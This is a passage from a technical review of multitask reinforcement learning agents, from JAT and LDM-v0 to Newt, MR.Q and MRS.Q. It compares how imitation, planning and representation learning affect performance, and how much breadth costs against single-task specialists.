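*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) introduced JAT, an open-source successor to Gato that is less than a sixth of its size. Gato could use more than 100 tokens on one image, which left room for few time steps in its 1,024-token memory. JAT compresses each observation into one vector and each action into another, so its memory covers 19 times as many Atari steps as Gato's. Its interquartile mean across about 150 tasks was 66% of the expert score, with interquartile means of 99% on BabyAI, 85% on MuJoCo (a set of simulated bodies), 66% on Meta-World and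 only 14% on Atari.

JAT failed completely on some Meta-World tasks, such as basketball. It receives no prompt or label, and all Meta-World tasks share the same observation and action formats, so Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that it sometimes could not distinguish between them. They also attribute some of JAT's poor results to its teachers. Its teacher for the game Asterix scored about 3,700 points, while a strong specialist algorithm called R2D2 scored 999,153. A perfect copy of that teacher would have a normalised score of 100% but less than half a percent of R2D2's points.

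### When a copy can beat its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a simple limit on imitation. Suppose k teachers f₁, …, f_k all face the same situations equally often. A student that fits their recordings perfectly chooses each action with the teachers' average probability:

f(a | s) = (1/k) × [f₁(a | s) + … + f_k(a | s)]

In Zhang and colleagues' setting, expected reward is an average over these probabilities, so the student's expected reward equals the average of the teachers' rewards. The student therefore cannot beat the best teacher.

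The limit disappears if the student always takes the most probable action. Suppose three teachers choose the right action with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, and spread their errors thinly over many wrong ones. A student that copies their average behavior is right 50% of the time. But the right action is also the teachers' most common choice, so a student that always takes that choice is right every time. This amounts to a majority vote, and it fails if the teachers make the same mistake.

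To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in online chess games between people below a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always chose the most probable move. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to less varied data, which leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct.

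A generalist can also surpass every teacher by following the right one on each task. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection and distinguish it from the majority vote, which they call denoising. Selection works if teachers appear in the data mostly where they are competent. Control recordings meet this condition almost by design, because each specialist is recorded on its own task. A network that copies 600 specialists has a higher average over the 600 tasks than any one of them, even if it never beats a specialist on that specialist's own task. The paper's third route, skill generalisation, combines the knowledge of several teachers to handle a case that none of them could. This would matter most on new tasks.

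Rewards offer another way past the limit, because they show which parts of the recordings are worth copying. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network of 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. The data covered the full training of two DQN agents per game, from clumsy early play to the finished policy, for a total of 4.1 billion steps. At each step, the network learned to predict the return the agent went on to earn, and then the action it took. It therefore learned how both good and bad players act, and how to tell them apart.

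During play, the network first picks a return and then an action typical of players who earned that return. To favour strong play, Lee and colleagues tilt the predicted probabilities towards high returns:

P(R | expert) ∝ P(R) × exp[10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)]

Suppose returns run from −20 to 100, and the network gives returns of 10, 40 and 70 probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. Tilting multiplies the weight by e^2.5, or about 12, for each extra 30 points, so the probabilities become about 6%, 27% and 66%. The agent then usually plays like the rare player who earned 70. A return with zero probability stays at zero, so the agent does not aim for returns that cannot occur.

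The agent scored 126% of the human level, compared with 101% for its training data, and beat plain behaviour cloning in 31 of the 41 games. Behaviour cloning improved when Lee and colleagues kept only the best 10% of episodes, but the return-conditioned agent still did better using all the data, including bad play. Beating the average recording is much easier than beating the best one, and specialists trained on single games still scored higher than the agent. The agent beat the best recorded score in several games, but that test counted only the agent's three best episodes. As with Gato, larger networks scored higher, here from 10 million to 200 million parameters.

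Recent work on language-model agents returns to Parisotto and colleagues' idea of letting the student act. Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, merged two specialists that plan a robot's actions into one network, with the relevant specialist grading every token of the student's own attempts. The student succeeded in 58.9% of tasks on average, compared with 56.9% for the specialists. This two-point lead comes from a single test run of 1,050 episodes and could be chance, but a student that only cloned recordings of the specialists did worse than they did. *REGEN* (2026) trains the generalist by offline reinforcement learning on the experience, including rewards, that specialists stored while they learned.

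### LDM-v0: three thousand environments

The largest test of copying so far, by number of environments, uses the plain method. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (Kulak, 2026) presents LDM-v0, a single network trained on about five times as many environments as Gato had tasks. Kulak's company, NeoInstinct, collected 146 public software libraries with about 15,000 environments, covering subjects such as robot arms, drones, trading, inventory management, cybersecurity and video games. Many of the libraries need conflicting versions of other software, so each runs in its own container behind a common interface.

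No single algorithm works well in every environment, so an automatic procedure chose the teachers. For each library, it tried up to 19 combinations of algorithm and settings on five environments and ranked them by their final scores. It then trained the three best combinations for 3 million steps on each environment, with at most 250 environments per library. Kulak discarded runs that showed no statistically significant improvement or whose final score was below 95% of the best policy's score in the same environment. This left about 4,000 teachers on 3,000 environments.

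The recordings cover each teacher's whole training run. Kulak replayed every recorded observation through the teacher's finished policy and stored the action that this policy would choose, instead of the one the teacher took at the time. The data therefore pair the messy situations of early training with competent actions. This should make the copy better at recovering from its own mistakes, although those mistakes may still lead to situations that no teacher met. The dataset contains 9.3 billion labelled transitions, or about 3 million per environment.

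LDM-v0 encodes each time step as one token. Small encoders turn the current observation and the previous action, reward and end-of-episode signal into vectors, and another layer merges them. The memory of 2,048 tokens therefore holds 2,048 time steps in any environment. The network has 308 million parameters. It gets no description of its task and starts each test with an empty memory, so it has to infer which environment it is in from observations and rewards. It keeps its history through ten consecutive episodes.

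Training LDM-v0 to copy the teachers took six days on 16 graphics processors, while producing the teachers and their recordings took twelve weeks on four servers.

LDM-v0 exceeds 80% of the reference performance on more than 1,600 environments, a little over half of those it was trained on, and matches the reference on about 1,000, or about a third. It falls below 80% on roughly 1,400. Kulak names many domains in which LDM-v0 does well, including drone control, simulated driving and Atari-style games, but does not analyse the failures.

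### How good are a thousand matched teachers?

The headline results of these agents are hard to compare because 100% means something different for each:

| Agent | Tasks | Parameters | Result | What 100% stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 604 | 1.2 billion | above 50% on over 450 tasks | the expert's best sustained score |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 41 | 200 million | 126% on average | human score |
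| JAT | about 150 | under 200 million | 66% on average | the teacher's average score |
| LDM-v0 | about 3,000 | 308 million | above 80% on over 1,600 environments | the teacher's average over the last tenth of its training |

LDM-v0 can score 100% without matching its teacher's finished policy. The scale sets 100% at the teacher's average score in the last tenth of training, when many teachers still took some random exploratory actions that lowered their average. LDM-v0 always takes its most probable action. Suppose a teacher averages 20 points in the first tenth of training, which Kulak sets as 0%, and 80 in the last tenth, and its finished policy earns 95 without exploration. LDM-v0 would get 100% for earning 80 points, but a perfect copy of the finished policy would get 125%. LDM-v0 may therefore be worse than the policy it was trained to imitate in some of the 1,000 "matched" environments.

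The teachers trained for only 3 million steps, which is ample for a small grid world but short for a video game. The DQN agents in Lee and colleagues' Atari data trained for 50 million steps per run, about 17 times as long. Kulak used default or preset settings and did not tune them for individual environments. The 95% filter does not solve this, because it compares each teacher only with others trained for equally long. LDM-v0's results on hard games show that it can reproduce a beginner or an intermediate player, but they are little evidence of whether the same network could hold a thousand expert policies.

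The number of environments also overstates the number of skills. The training data come from 90 of the collection's 146 libraries. Six libraries with unrelated names and purposes each list between 934 and 955 environments, which suggests that they all include the same default set. These six supply about 1,240 of the 3,000 training environments, or roughly 40%. Another 70 are from Super Mario Bros. Kulak acknowledges that some libraries consist largely of closely related tasks. The number of distinct skills would be well below 3,000, but probably still higher than for any earlier agent of this kind, because many unrelated domains remain.

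All of these results come from environments in the training data. Fresh episodes test whether the agent can handle new starting conditions only if the environment varies those conditions. Rusu and colleagues worried that a student could memorise long sequences of moves in Atari games, which are nearly deterministic, so they started their tests from positions that human players had reached. Kulak's tests took no such precaution. Kulak did not set out to study new environments and leaves open whether LDM-v0 has learned general strategies or mostly separate behaviour for each environment.

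It is also unclear why so many environments fall short of 80%. If the network were too small, a larger one should help. Kulak trained versions with 32, 70, 308 and 736 million parameters and counted the environments on which each reached 80% of the reference. The count rose substantially up to 308 million and then levelled off. But because of memory limits, Kulak trained the largest version with batches of 384 examples instead of 1,024, and did not report tuning its learning rate separately, so the plateau may reflect worse training. The shortfall could also come from accumulated mistakes, or from near-identical environments that the agent cannot tell apart, as Gallouédec and colleagues suspected with JAT. Training the 308-million version with the smaller batch would show how much of the plateau is due to network size.

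## Can one agent learn hundreds of tasks by trial and error?

Producing the specialists that Kulak's generalist copied took far longer than training the generalist. A generalist that learned by trial and error could do without most of this preparation, but it would face all the problems of learning from reward that copying avoids. Hansen and colleagues trained such an agent, Newt, on the 200 tasks of their benchmark, MMBench. Newt still gets a few demonstrations of each task before it starts learning by trial and error.

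### Two hundred tasks in one format

MMBench's training tasks come from ten domains. The largest are Meta-World (49 tasks for a robot arm), ManiSkill3 (36 tasks for a range of simulated robots) and Atari (27 games). Others cover walking, mazes and classic control problems. Hansen and colleagues took 159 tasks from earlier benchmarks and added 41 of their own, including 19 from a new set of small arcade-style games called MiniArcade. They kept another 20 tasks out of training to test transfer.

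The simplest tasks have observations of three numbers and actions of one, while others have observations of up to 128 numbers and actions of up to 12. Episodes last from 25 to 1,000 steps. So that one network can handle every task, Newt uses 128 numbers for every observation and 16 for every action, and a mask marks the slots that a task doesn't use. Atari games don't provide a list of positions and speeds, so the agent receives the 128 bytes of the console's memory. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how much learning one game can help with another. The same byte might hold the player's position in one game and the number of lives in the next.

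Each task has one fixed instruction, which describes the body and then the goal. In the game Rocket Collect, for example, the instruction describes a rocket with a main engine and a side thruster, then the goal of collecting coins while avoiding asteroids. Each task also comes with 10 to 40 demonstrations by a specialist, from which Hansen and colleagues removed failed episodes and those with unusually low returns. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) has since extended the benchmark to 210 tasks and added 65,600 recorded episodes with video.

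### Newt's world model

Newt learns a *world model*, which predicts what follows from an action. The default version has 20 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Gato's size, and consists of these parts:

- The language encoder is CLIP, an existing model that matches pictures with captions. It turns the instruction into a vector g of 512 numbers.
- The state encoder, z = h(s, g), compresses the observation s and the instruction into a *latent state* z, also 512 numbers.
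- The dynamics network, z′ = d(z, a, g), predicts the next latent state after action a.
- The reward network, R(z, a, g), predicts the immediate reward.
- The value network, Q(z, a, g), predicts the return. Newt has five copies of it, which together take up more than half of the parameters.
- The policy prior, p(z, g), proposes an action directly.

Many world models predict the whole next image or observation. Newt predicts only the next latent state, which saves computation and lets the encoder drop details irrelevant to reward.

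For each training update, Newt takes short sequences of recorded steps. It encodes the first observation of a sequence and runs the dynamics network forward through the recorded actions, feeding each predicted latent state into the next prediction. The loss adds up three errors at every step:

loss = Σₜ λᵗ × [ 20 × |z′ₜ − h(s′ₜ, g)|² + 0.1 × CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + 0.1 × CE(q̂ₜ, qₜ) ]

The first term compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the observation s′ that actually followed. The second and third compare the predicted reward r̂ and value q̂ with their targets. CE is cross-entropy over 101 bins on a logarithmic scale, so a single network can handle tiny and huge returns. With λ = 0.5, errors at each later step count half as much as those at the step before. The value target is the usual one, except that a slowly changing copy of the value networks estimates the next step's value.

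The encoder could minimise the first term by turning every observation into the same 512 numbers, which would make the next latent state trivial to predict but useless. To discourage this, Newt treats the encoding of s′ as a fixed target, so training moves the prediction towards the encoding and never the other way round. The other two terms also help, because a latent state that never changed would be no use for predicting rewards.

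### Choosing an action by planning

When Newt acts, it doesn't simply follow its policy prior. It uses the world model to test sequences of three actions and gives each sequence a score:

score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + γ³q̂₃

Here r̂₀, r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the predicted rewards for the three steps, and q̂₃ is the estimated value of everything afterwards. The search then goes as follows:

1. Newt samples 512 action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution. The policy prior supplies 24 of them.
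2. It scores every sequence with the world model and keeps the best 64.
3. It refits the distribution to these 64, giving more weight to the higher scores, and samples again.
4. After six rounds, it draws one sequence from the final distribution, carries out only the first action, and plans afresh from the next observation.

Newt therefore tries out about 3,000 imagined sequences for every real action.

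With such a short horizon, the score depends mostly on the value estimate. If a task gave the same reward at every step indefinitely, q̂₃ would make up γ³ of the score, or about 86% when γ is 0.95 and 98.5% when γ is 0.995. Planning can correct the policy's next few moves, but it will choose bad actions if the value function is bad.

Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, even with a perfect model. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine make reward unreachable. A random search of 1,000 sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right three actions in a row. For ten actions, the chance is about one in ten million. Newt's policy prior and repeated refitting make its search much better than random, but the number of possible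 sequences still grows exponentially with their length.

### Four uses of the demonstrations

The first use is pretraining, which covers all of Newt's parts. Earlier methods had usually pretrained only the encoder or the policy.

The second use is in the switch from pretraining to practice. Right after pretraining, planning works worse than the policy prior because the value function is still inaccurate. Newt therefore starts its search close to the prior's actions and gradually removes this bias between 2 million and 12 million steps.

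Third, half of every training batch comes from the demonstrations. Judging by the episode lengths, the demonstrations contain only about 2 million steps, compared with 100 million steps of practice, so Newt trains on each demonstrated step far more often than on each of its own.

Finally, the policy prior's loss includes a cloning term, so the policy learns to imitate the actions in the stored data as well as to choose actions with a high estimated value. Imitating demonstrations is ordinary behaviour cloning, but the planner chose the actions in the practice data, so imitating those gradually teaches the policy the results of the planner's search.

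### Results after 100 million steps

Newt reached an average score of 0.44 after 100 million steps, higher than any of the multitask baselines: a policy cloned from the same demonstrations, PPO, and FastTD3, a version of TD3 for many parallel environments. Hansen and colleagues tuned PPO for the benchmark and roughly doubled its score, but it still scored below FastTD3 and Newt.

The comparison with PPO and FastTD3 is less informative than it looks. Newt uses demonstrations in four ways, and the descriptions of the two baselines mention none. The step budget also puts PPO at a disadvantage because PPO can't reuse old data. PPO had 20 million steps per task in the 50-task MTBench runs, but 500,000 in this comparison.

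The scores differ widely between domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Newt at 20 million steps | Newt at 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3 (various robots) | 36 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 49 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| DMControl (simulated bodies) | 21 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| MiniArcade (small arcade games) | 19 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| RoboDesk (robot arm at a desk) | 6 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| DMControl Extended (more bodies and motions) | 16 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
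| Box2D (two-dimensional walkers and landers) | 8 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| OGBench (mazes and ball-pushing) | 12 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | 6 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Atari | 27 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Meta-World and ManiSkill3 account for about four fifths of the improvement after 20 million steps. In Atari, another 80 million steps brought no improvement.

In MuJoCo, Box2D and Atari, Newt often did little better than the policy cloned from demonstrations, so practice added little. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the tasks in these domains are too unlike the others. The strong progress on robot arms is consistent with this, since many of those tasks share the same movements. But the explanation fits Box2D poorly, because its eight tasks are variants of just two environments, a two-legged walker and a lunar lander. It also doesn't easily explain why Newt clearly beat the other methods in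 MiniArcade, whose 14 games are quite different. In Atari, sparse rewards and the need to read the console's raw memory also make learning harder.

Besides the language instructions, each way of using the demonstrations helped by itself, and combining them all worked best. Hansen and colleagues also tried networks of 2, 5, 20 and 80 million parameters and several batch sizes. Larger networks and batches helped up to a point, and the researchers suggest that the best sizes for both increase with the number of tasks.

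Adding camera images and training for another 30 million steps raised the average by only 0.004. Scores rose by 0.125 on RoboDesk and 0.069 on Meta-World but fell by 0.029 on DMControl. Some of the gains may come from the extra training rather than the images, because the comparison is with the agent before those 30 million steps.

### Acting with eyes closed

A world model also allows *open-loop* control, in which the agent plans a long sequence of actions and carries it out without observing the results. This is a demanding test of the model because its errors go uncorrected along the way. Hansen and colleagues report that Newt's open-loop performance is close to its performance under normal control in most tasks.

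Their measurements on eight tasks support a weaker claim. The figures below give performance as a share of Newt's performance when it observes and replans at every step.

| Task | One third of the way | Two thirds | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plans of 48 steps* | | | |
| Walker Walk | 68% | 40% | 25% |
| Finger Turn Hard | 41% | 39% | 29% |
| Assault (Atari) | 0% | 10% | 8% |
| Lunarlander Takeoff | 67% | 40% | 34% |
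| Average | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| *Plans of 24 steps* | | | |
| Point Maze | 88% | 67% | 37% |
| Pick Screwdriver | 95% | 89% | 83% |
| Poke Cube | 50% | 38% | 35% |
| Push Green | 95% | 89% | 83% |
| Average | 82% | 71% | 60% |

Only two of the eight tasks, picking up a screwdriver and pushing a green button, stayed above half of normal performance to the end. The length of the plan explains only part of the difference between the two groups, since after 16 steps the first four tasks averaged 44% and the other four 71%. The walker's predicted motion drifted from its real motion, the lander did not slow down when it reached its target, and the model could not predict random events in Assault.

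Still, retaining any useful control after 48 steps is notable for a model trained to predict only three steps ahead. Newt never relies on such long predictions in normal operation, so their decay explains little of its benchmark scores.

### MR.Q: prediction without planning

In June 2026, Obando-Ceron and colleagues challenged the need for planning. They used MR.Q, an algorithm that Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues designed for single tasks in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Like Newt, MR.Q has an encoder and learns to predict the next latent state and the reward. It also predicts whether the episode will end. But it uses these predictions only as extra training signals for the encoder, and a policy network picks each action in one pass, without planning.

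The loss has two parts:

loss = value-learning loss + λ × prediction loss

The idea behind the second part is that a representation good for predicting rewards and next states should also make values easy to compute. Suppose, as an idealisation, that a vector z describes the current state and action, that the reward is w·z for some fixed vector w, and that the next such vector under the current policy is Mz for some fixed matrix M. The expected return is then

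w·z + γw·Mz + γ²w·M²z + … = w·(I + γM + γ²M² + …)z

This is a fixed linear function of z, the simplest kind for a network to learn. Real tasks satisfy these conditions only roughly. The prediction targets also provide much more information than the reward. At every step, the agent can compare hundreds of predicted numbers with what happened, even in a task where it has never earned a reward.

The rest of MR.Q follows TD3, which trains a policy network and two value networks and uses the lower of the two value estimates to guard against overestimation.

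Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran their main comparison at 10 million steps, apparently with a separate agent for each domain. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten domains, in both learning speed and final score. It kept its advantage in selected runs of up to 50 million steps and did better with camera images in the five domains where they tried them. Because MR.Q skips the search, it reached high scores in fewer hours of computing.

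The gap was smaller in a joint run on all 200 tasks, the comparison that most resembles Newt's original test. MR.Q learned faster, scoring 0.11 to Newt's 0.08 after 2 million steps, but its lead then shrank to between 5% and 8%, and the two agents finished with similar scores. None of the comparisons extends to the 100 million steps of Newt's main result.

### Is representation learning the cause?

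Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that multitask agents scale mainly because of representation learning, not planning. Their scores support the claim that an agent can match Newt without planning, for budgets of up to 50 million steps. They have much weaker evidence for the separate claim that predictive representations explain MR.Q's success.

Newt also trains its encoder by predicting latent states and rewards, so predictive representations alone can't explain why one agent beats the other.

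A more direct test removed MR.Q's encoder and prediction losses, leaving a plain TD3 agent that received the raw observation and the instruction vector. MR.Q beat this agent in three of the four domains tested and roughly equalled it in the fourth, so the encoder and predictions seem to help. But plain TD3 also matched or beat Newt in all four domains, so planning and learned representations weren't necessary to match Newt there.

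The test also changed two things at once. MR.Q might have won because of its prediction losses, or simply because it has an encoder. The encoder adds layers and mixes the observation with the instruction before the policy and value networks use them. Testing an agent that keeps the encoder but trains it only on values would help separate these explanations.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues offer further evidence that the predictions matter. In DMControl Extended, capturing 95% of the variation in MR.Q's internal features took 89 independent directions, against 21 without the encoder. In MuJoCo, the figures were 66 and 15. MR.Q's value network also had fewer silent neurons and a lower loss. These differences accompanied better performance, but it's unclear which caused which. In a cleaner experiment on two single tasks, PPO with added prediction losses beat plain PPO at each of four network sizes.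 That result supports predictive learning in general, but the experiment didn't involve Newt or multitask training.

Plain TD3's strong result against Newt is puzzling, because Hansen and colleagues had found FastTD3, a close relative of TD3, clearly worse than Newt. The training budget may be one reason. With its original settings, Newt's planner stays biased until 12 million steps, so a 10-million-step run would end before the agent could plan freely. Newt may also have trained without demonstrations. Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not mention them in their training protocol, and a score of 0.08 after 2 million steps seems low for an agent that has already trained on 4,020 expert episodes. If Newt had no demonstrations, the two agents had equal data, but Newt lacked something its design depends on. If it had them, MR.Q's result is more impressive.

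### When does planning help?

Hansen and colleagues tested planning by having Newt's policy prior choose the actions instead. Performance fell in most domains, though not in MuJoCo, and they conclude that planning plays a key role. Because the rest of the agent stays the same, this is a better test of planning than any comparison between Newt and MR.Q. But it only measures how much planning helps Newt, whose policy prior serves partly to help the planner. The cloning term normally trains the policy to imitate the planner's choices. In an agent that practised without planning, the same term would pull the policy back towards its older, worse actions. A policy designed to work without a planner might lose much less performance.

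Chang and colleagues ran the most informative test, though on single tasks. They added the planner from TD-MPC2, Newt's predecessor, to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. Planning improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 DMControl tasks but made MR.Q worse on all 12, even though MR.Q's predictions were about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. On five MuJoCo tasks, planning harmed each agent on four, which resembles the exception in Newt's own results.

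They trace the harm to overestimated values. The value function learns from the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

which assumes that the policy π will choose the next action. When a planner collects the data, the agent often does something else. The value of π's choice then remains untested, and if the estimate is too high, no experience corrects it. The planner makes matters worse by searching for high estimates, including mistaken ones.

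Their remedy, MRS.Q, trains ten value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in both the training target and the planner. If the ten estimates for an unfamiliar action range from 4 to 9, the agent uses 4. The table gives average scores after 1 million steps on each task. The MuJoCo scores are relative to TD3, and the others are returns divided by 1,000.

| Agent | MuJoCo | DMControl | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
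|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no planning | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q, planning and ten value networks | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q beat the original MR.Q on three of the four benchmarks and fell slightly behind on DMControl. Some of the gain comes from the extra value networks and a few smaller changes, so planning does not account for all of it. The results still show that planning and predictive representations can work together, and that whether planning helps depends heavily on the value function. Overestimation could be an even bigger problem in a multitask agent, where training on one task can disturb the value estimates for another, but Chang and colleagues did not test this.

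A world model can also improve an agent without any search when the agent acts. *PWM* describes a method that trains one world model on recorded data from many tasks, then uses it to train a separate policy for each task in under ten minutes. On a set of 80 tasks, the method earned up to 27% more reward than earlier methods. It does not produce a single generalist policy, but it shows that a multitask world model can be useful for training policies as well as for planning or shaping an encoder.

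To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train the same agent on all 200 tasks for 100 million steps, with and without the prediction losses and with and without the planner, using the same demonstrations. The existing experiments change several of these factors at once, stop early, or cover only single tasks. They give good reason to start with an agent that doesn't plan, since it is simpler and faster and has so far matched Newt, but they do not yet show that planning would add nothing to a well-designed agent with a more cautious value function.

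## How much performance on each task does breadth cost?

An agent that learns 200 tasks in one network may do worse at each task than an agent that learns only that one. Hansen and colleagues measured this difference by comparing Newt with the 200 TD-MPC2 specialists that supplied its demonstrations. After 100 million steps in total, or 500,000 per task, the specialists averaged 0.65 and Newt averaged 0.44, about a third less. The specialists reached 0.80 after a billion steps.

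The gap varied widely between domains. The step counts in this table are totals across all 200 tasks:

| Domain | Newt, 20 million | Specialists, 20 million | Newt, 100 million | Specialists, 100 million | Specialists, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| DMControl | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Meta-World | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
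| DMControl Extended | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| MiniArcade | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| RoboDesk | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Atari | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| OGBench | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Box2D | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| MuJoCo | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| All 200 tasks | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

(Newt's ten domain scores at 20 million steps actually average 0.34 when weighted by number of tasks, not the published 0.31. The specialists lead on either figure.)

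At 100 million steps, the specialists led in all ten domains. Newt came closest in ManiSkill3, with 90% of their score, and did worst in MuJoCo, with 31%. It generally scored closer to the specialists in domains with more tasks. The three domains with fewer than ten tasks were MuJoCo, Box2D (38%) and RoboDesk (57%), while Newt reached 71% in Meta-World, which has 49 tasks. Atari is the main exception, with 27 tasks and 54%. In a large domain, Newt can learn about each task from more tasks like it, which would explain the pattern. But large domains also make up more of Newt's training, so it may simply have fit best to the domains that count most in its average.

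### An early lead that disappears

At 20 million steps, Newt was clearly ahead of the specialists in DMControl and ManiSkill3, and very slightly ahead in DMControl Extended and Atari. Over the next 80 million steps, its DMControl score rose by 0.01 while the specialists' rose by 0.35. In ManiSkill3, Newt gained 0.17 and the specialists gained 0.41.

One natural explanation is that sharing experience across tasks helps early in training, while interference between tasks hurts later. At 20 million total steps, a specialist has trained for only 100,000 steps, all on its own task. Newt has trained for 20 million steps across all its tasks, and learning to grip a cube may help it grip a screwdriver. With more practice, the specialist learns to grip too, so Newt gains less of an advantage from its experience on other tasks. What remains to be learned is mostly specific to one task, so training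 on the others interferes more than it helps.

RoboDesk may show this harm directly, since Newt's score there fell from 0.42 to 0.38 while its data grew fivefold. But RoboDesk has only six tasks, so a drop of 24 percentage points in the success rate on one of them would produce the whole decline.

A simpler explanation for the early lead is that Newt started with expert demonstrations of every task, while the specialists started with none. This advantage would also fade as practice data accumulated. But it can't fully explain the lead, because Newt had demonstrations in Meta-World too and was already 0.21 behind there at 20 million steps. Giving the specialists the same demonstrations would show how much of the early lead came from sharing.

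The later slowdown is also ambiguous, because a network that is too small, or that trains too little on each task, would stop improving early even if the tasks never conflicted.

### What the comparison leaves unequal

The demonstrations give Newt a larger advantage than their number alone would, because the specialists produced them after a billion steps of training. They show behaviour that the specialists had not yet learned at 100 million steps. Newt still scored lower, so if this were the only difference between the two sides, the true loss from breadth would be greater than 0.21.

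Network size, however, favors the specialists. Newt has 20 million parameters for all 200 tasks, while each specialist has its own network. Even if each specialist had only a million parameters, the 200 specialists together would have ten times as many as Newt. This somewhat overstates their advantage, because each network has to learn many of the same things separately. Still, *TD-MPC2* (2023) reports that multitask agents trained on 80 tasks became more capable as their networks grew from 1 million to 317 million parameters, so some of Newt's shortfall may come from its small size.

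Newt and the specialists also differ in how much they train on the data they collect. Newt makes 0.075 updates per step, or 7.5 million over the whole run. Each update uses 1,024 short sequences, half of them from demonstrations, so it includes an average of two or three sequences per task that Newt collected itself. A specialist uses every update for its one task. If the specialists made one update per step, a common setting for this kind of algorithm, they would make 100 million updates in total.

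But more updates might not help Newt much. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues increased the number of updates per step for both agents, MR.Q kept improving, while Newt improved slowly and with diminishing returns. So too little training probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it may explain more of it in other generalists.

With equal data, the specialists scored higher than Newt, the generalist, and would also have taken less computing time to train. At the speed of their full training runs, all 200 together would have needed about 120 processor-hours for 100 million steps, compared with Newt's 220.

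No one has yet compared Newt with the specialists while giving both sides the same demonstrations, total network size and number of updates. The specialists led in every domain, so breadth probably lowered Newt's performance, but the 0.21 figure is specific to this experimental design.

### Robot tasks with closer budgets

Two comparisons from late 2026 remove some of these differences.

*UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trains a robot hand to manipulate ten objects. The researchers trained ten specialists for 1,000 updates each and one multitask agent for 10,000 updates. Every run used the same observations, rewards and network settings. Each also used 8,192 parallel simulations, so the multitask agent had as many updates and as much data as all the specialists together. It finished training with a success rate of 56.0%, while the specialists averaged about 94% in their final tests.

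These two figures come from different tests, one at the end of training and one afterwards, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points. All ten tasks involve the same hand, so the result suggests that combining even similar tasks can reduce performance. In *SEAgent* (2025), an agent that operates computer software also did worse than application specialists when it trained on all the applications at once.

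A generalist trained to copy the specialists' successful attempts recovered part of the loss, reaching 68.3%, but it remained 26 points below them. Some of that gap arose because the specialists had access to the exact state of the simulation and to human reference motions, while the generalist had only the sensor readings available on a real robot. Copying does not reliably close the gap in other settings either. LDM-v0, for example, matched its references on only about a third of its training environments.

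Breadth reduced performance on each task much less in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026). The study started with π0.5, a robot policy that had already learned a wide range of manipulation skills by imitation. A simulated robot had to pick up household objects, and each task combined an object with a room. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on 1 to 144 tasks at a time, with ten rounds of 20 episodes per task, so adding tasks never reduced the data for each one.

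The starting policy succeeded about 30% of the time. After training, agents that practised one task performed only slightly better on it, on average, than agents that practised many tasks performed on theirs. The single-task results come from separate runs on a box and a spatula, so the comparison isn't task by task, though Korniak and colleagues chose the larger sets to be about equally difficult for the starting policy. On LIBERO, a benchmark with much more varied tasks, the single-task agents' advantage seemed larger.

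A direct comparison of joint and separate training on 16 tasks used a method that leaves the policy unchanged and trains a value function to choose the best of 32 actions the policy proposes. With the same data, one joint run improved performance about as much as 16 separate runs but needed 2.9 times fewer gradient steps. The tasks share much of what the value function has to learn, and the joint run learned it only once.

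Pretraining probably helps to explain why breadth reduced performance on each task so little. π0.5 could already reach and grasp, so reinforcement learning had less to change, and updates for different tasks were less likely to conflict. Training on a single task, meanwhile, often made the policy worse at picking up other objects.

### Minigames where breadth helped

In other comparisons, the generalist did better. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (Choe, Sullivan and Suárez, 2024) introduces Meta MMO, a set of small games built from one large multiplayer simulation. In Race to the Center, the first agent to reach the middle of the map wins. In Protect the King, a team is eliminated when its leader dies. Other games reward survival, team combat or holding territory.

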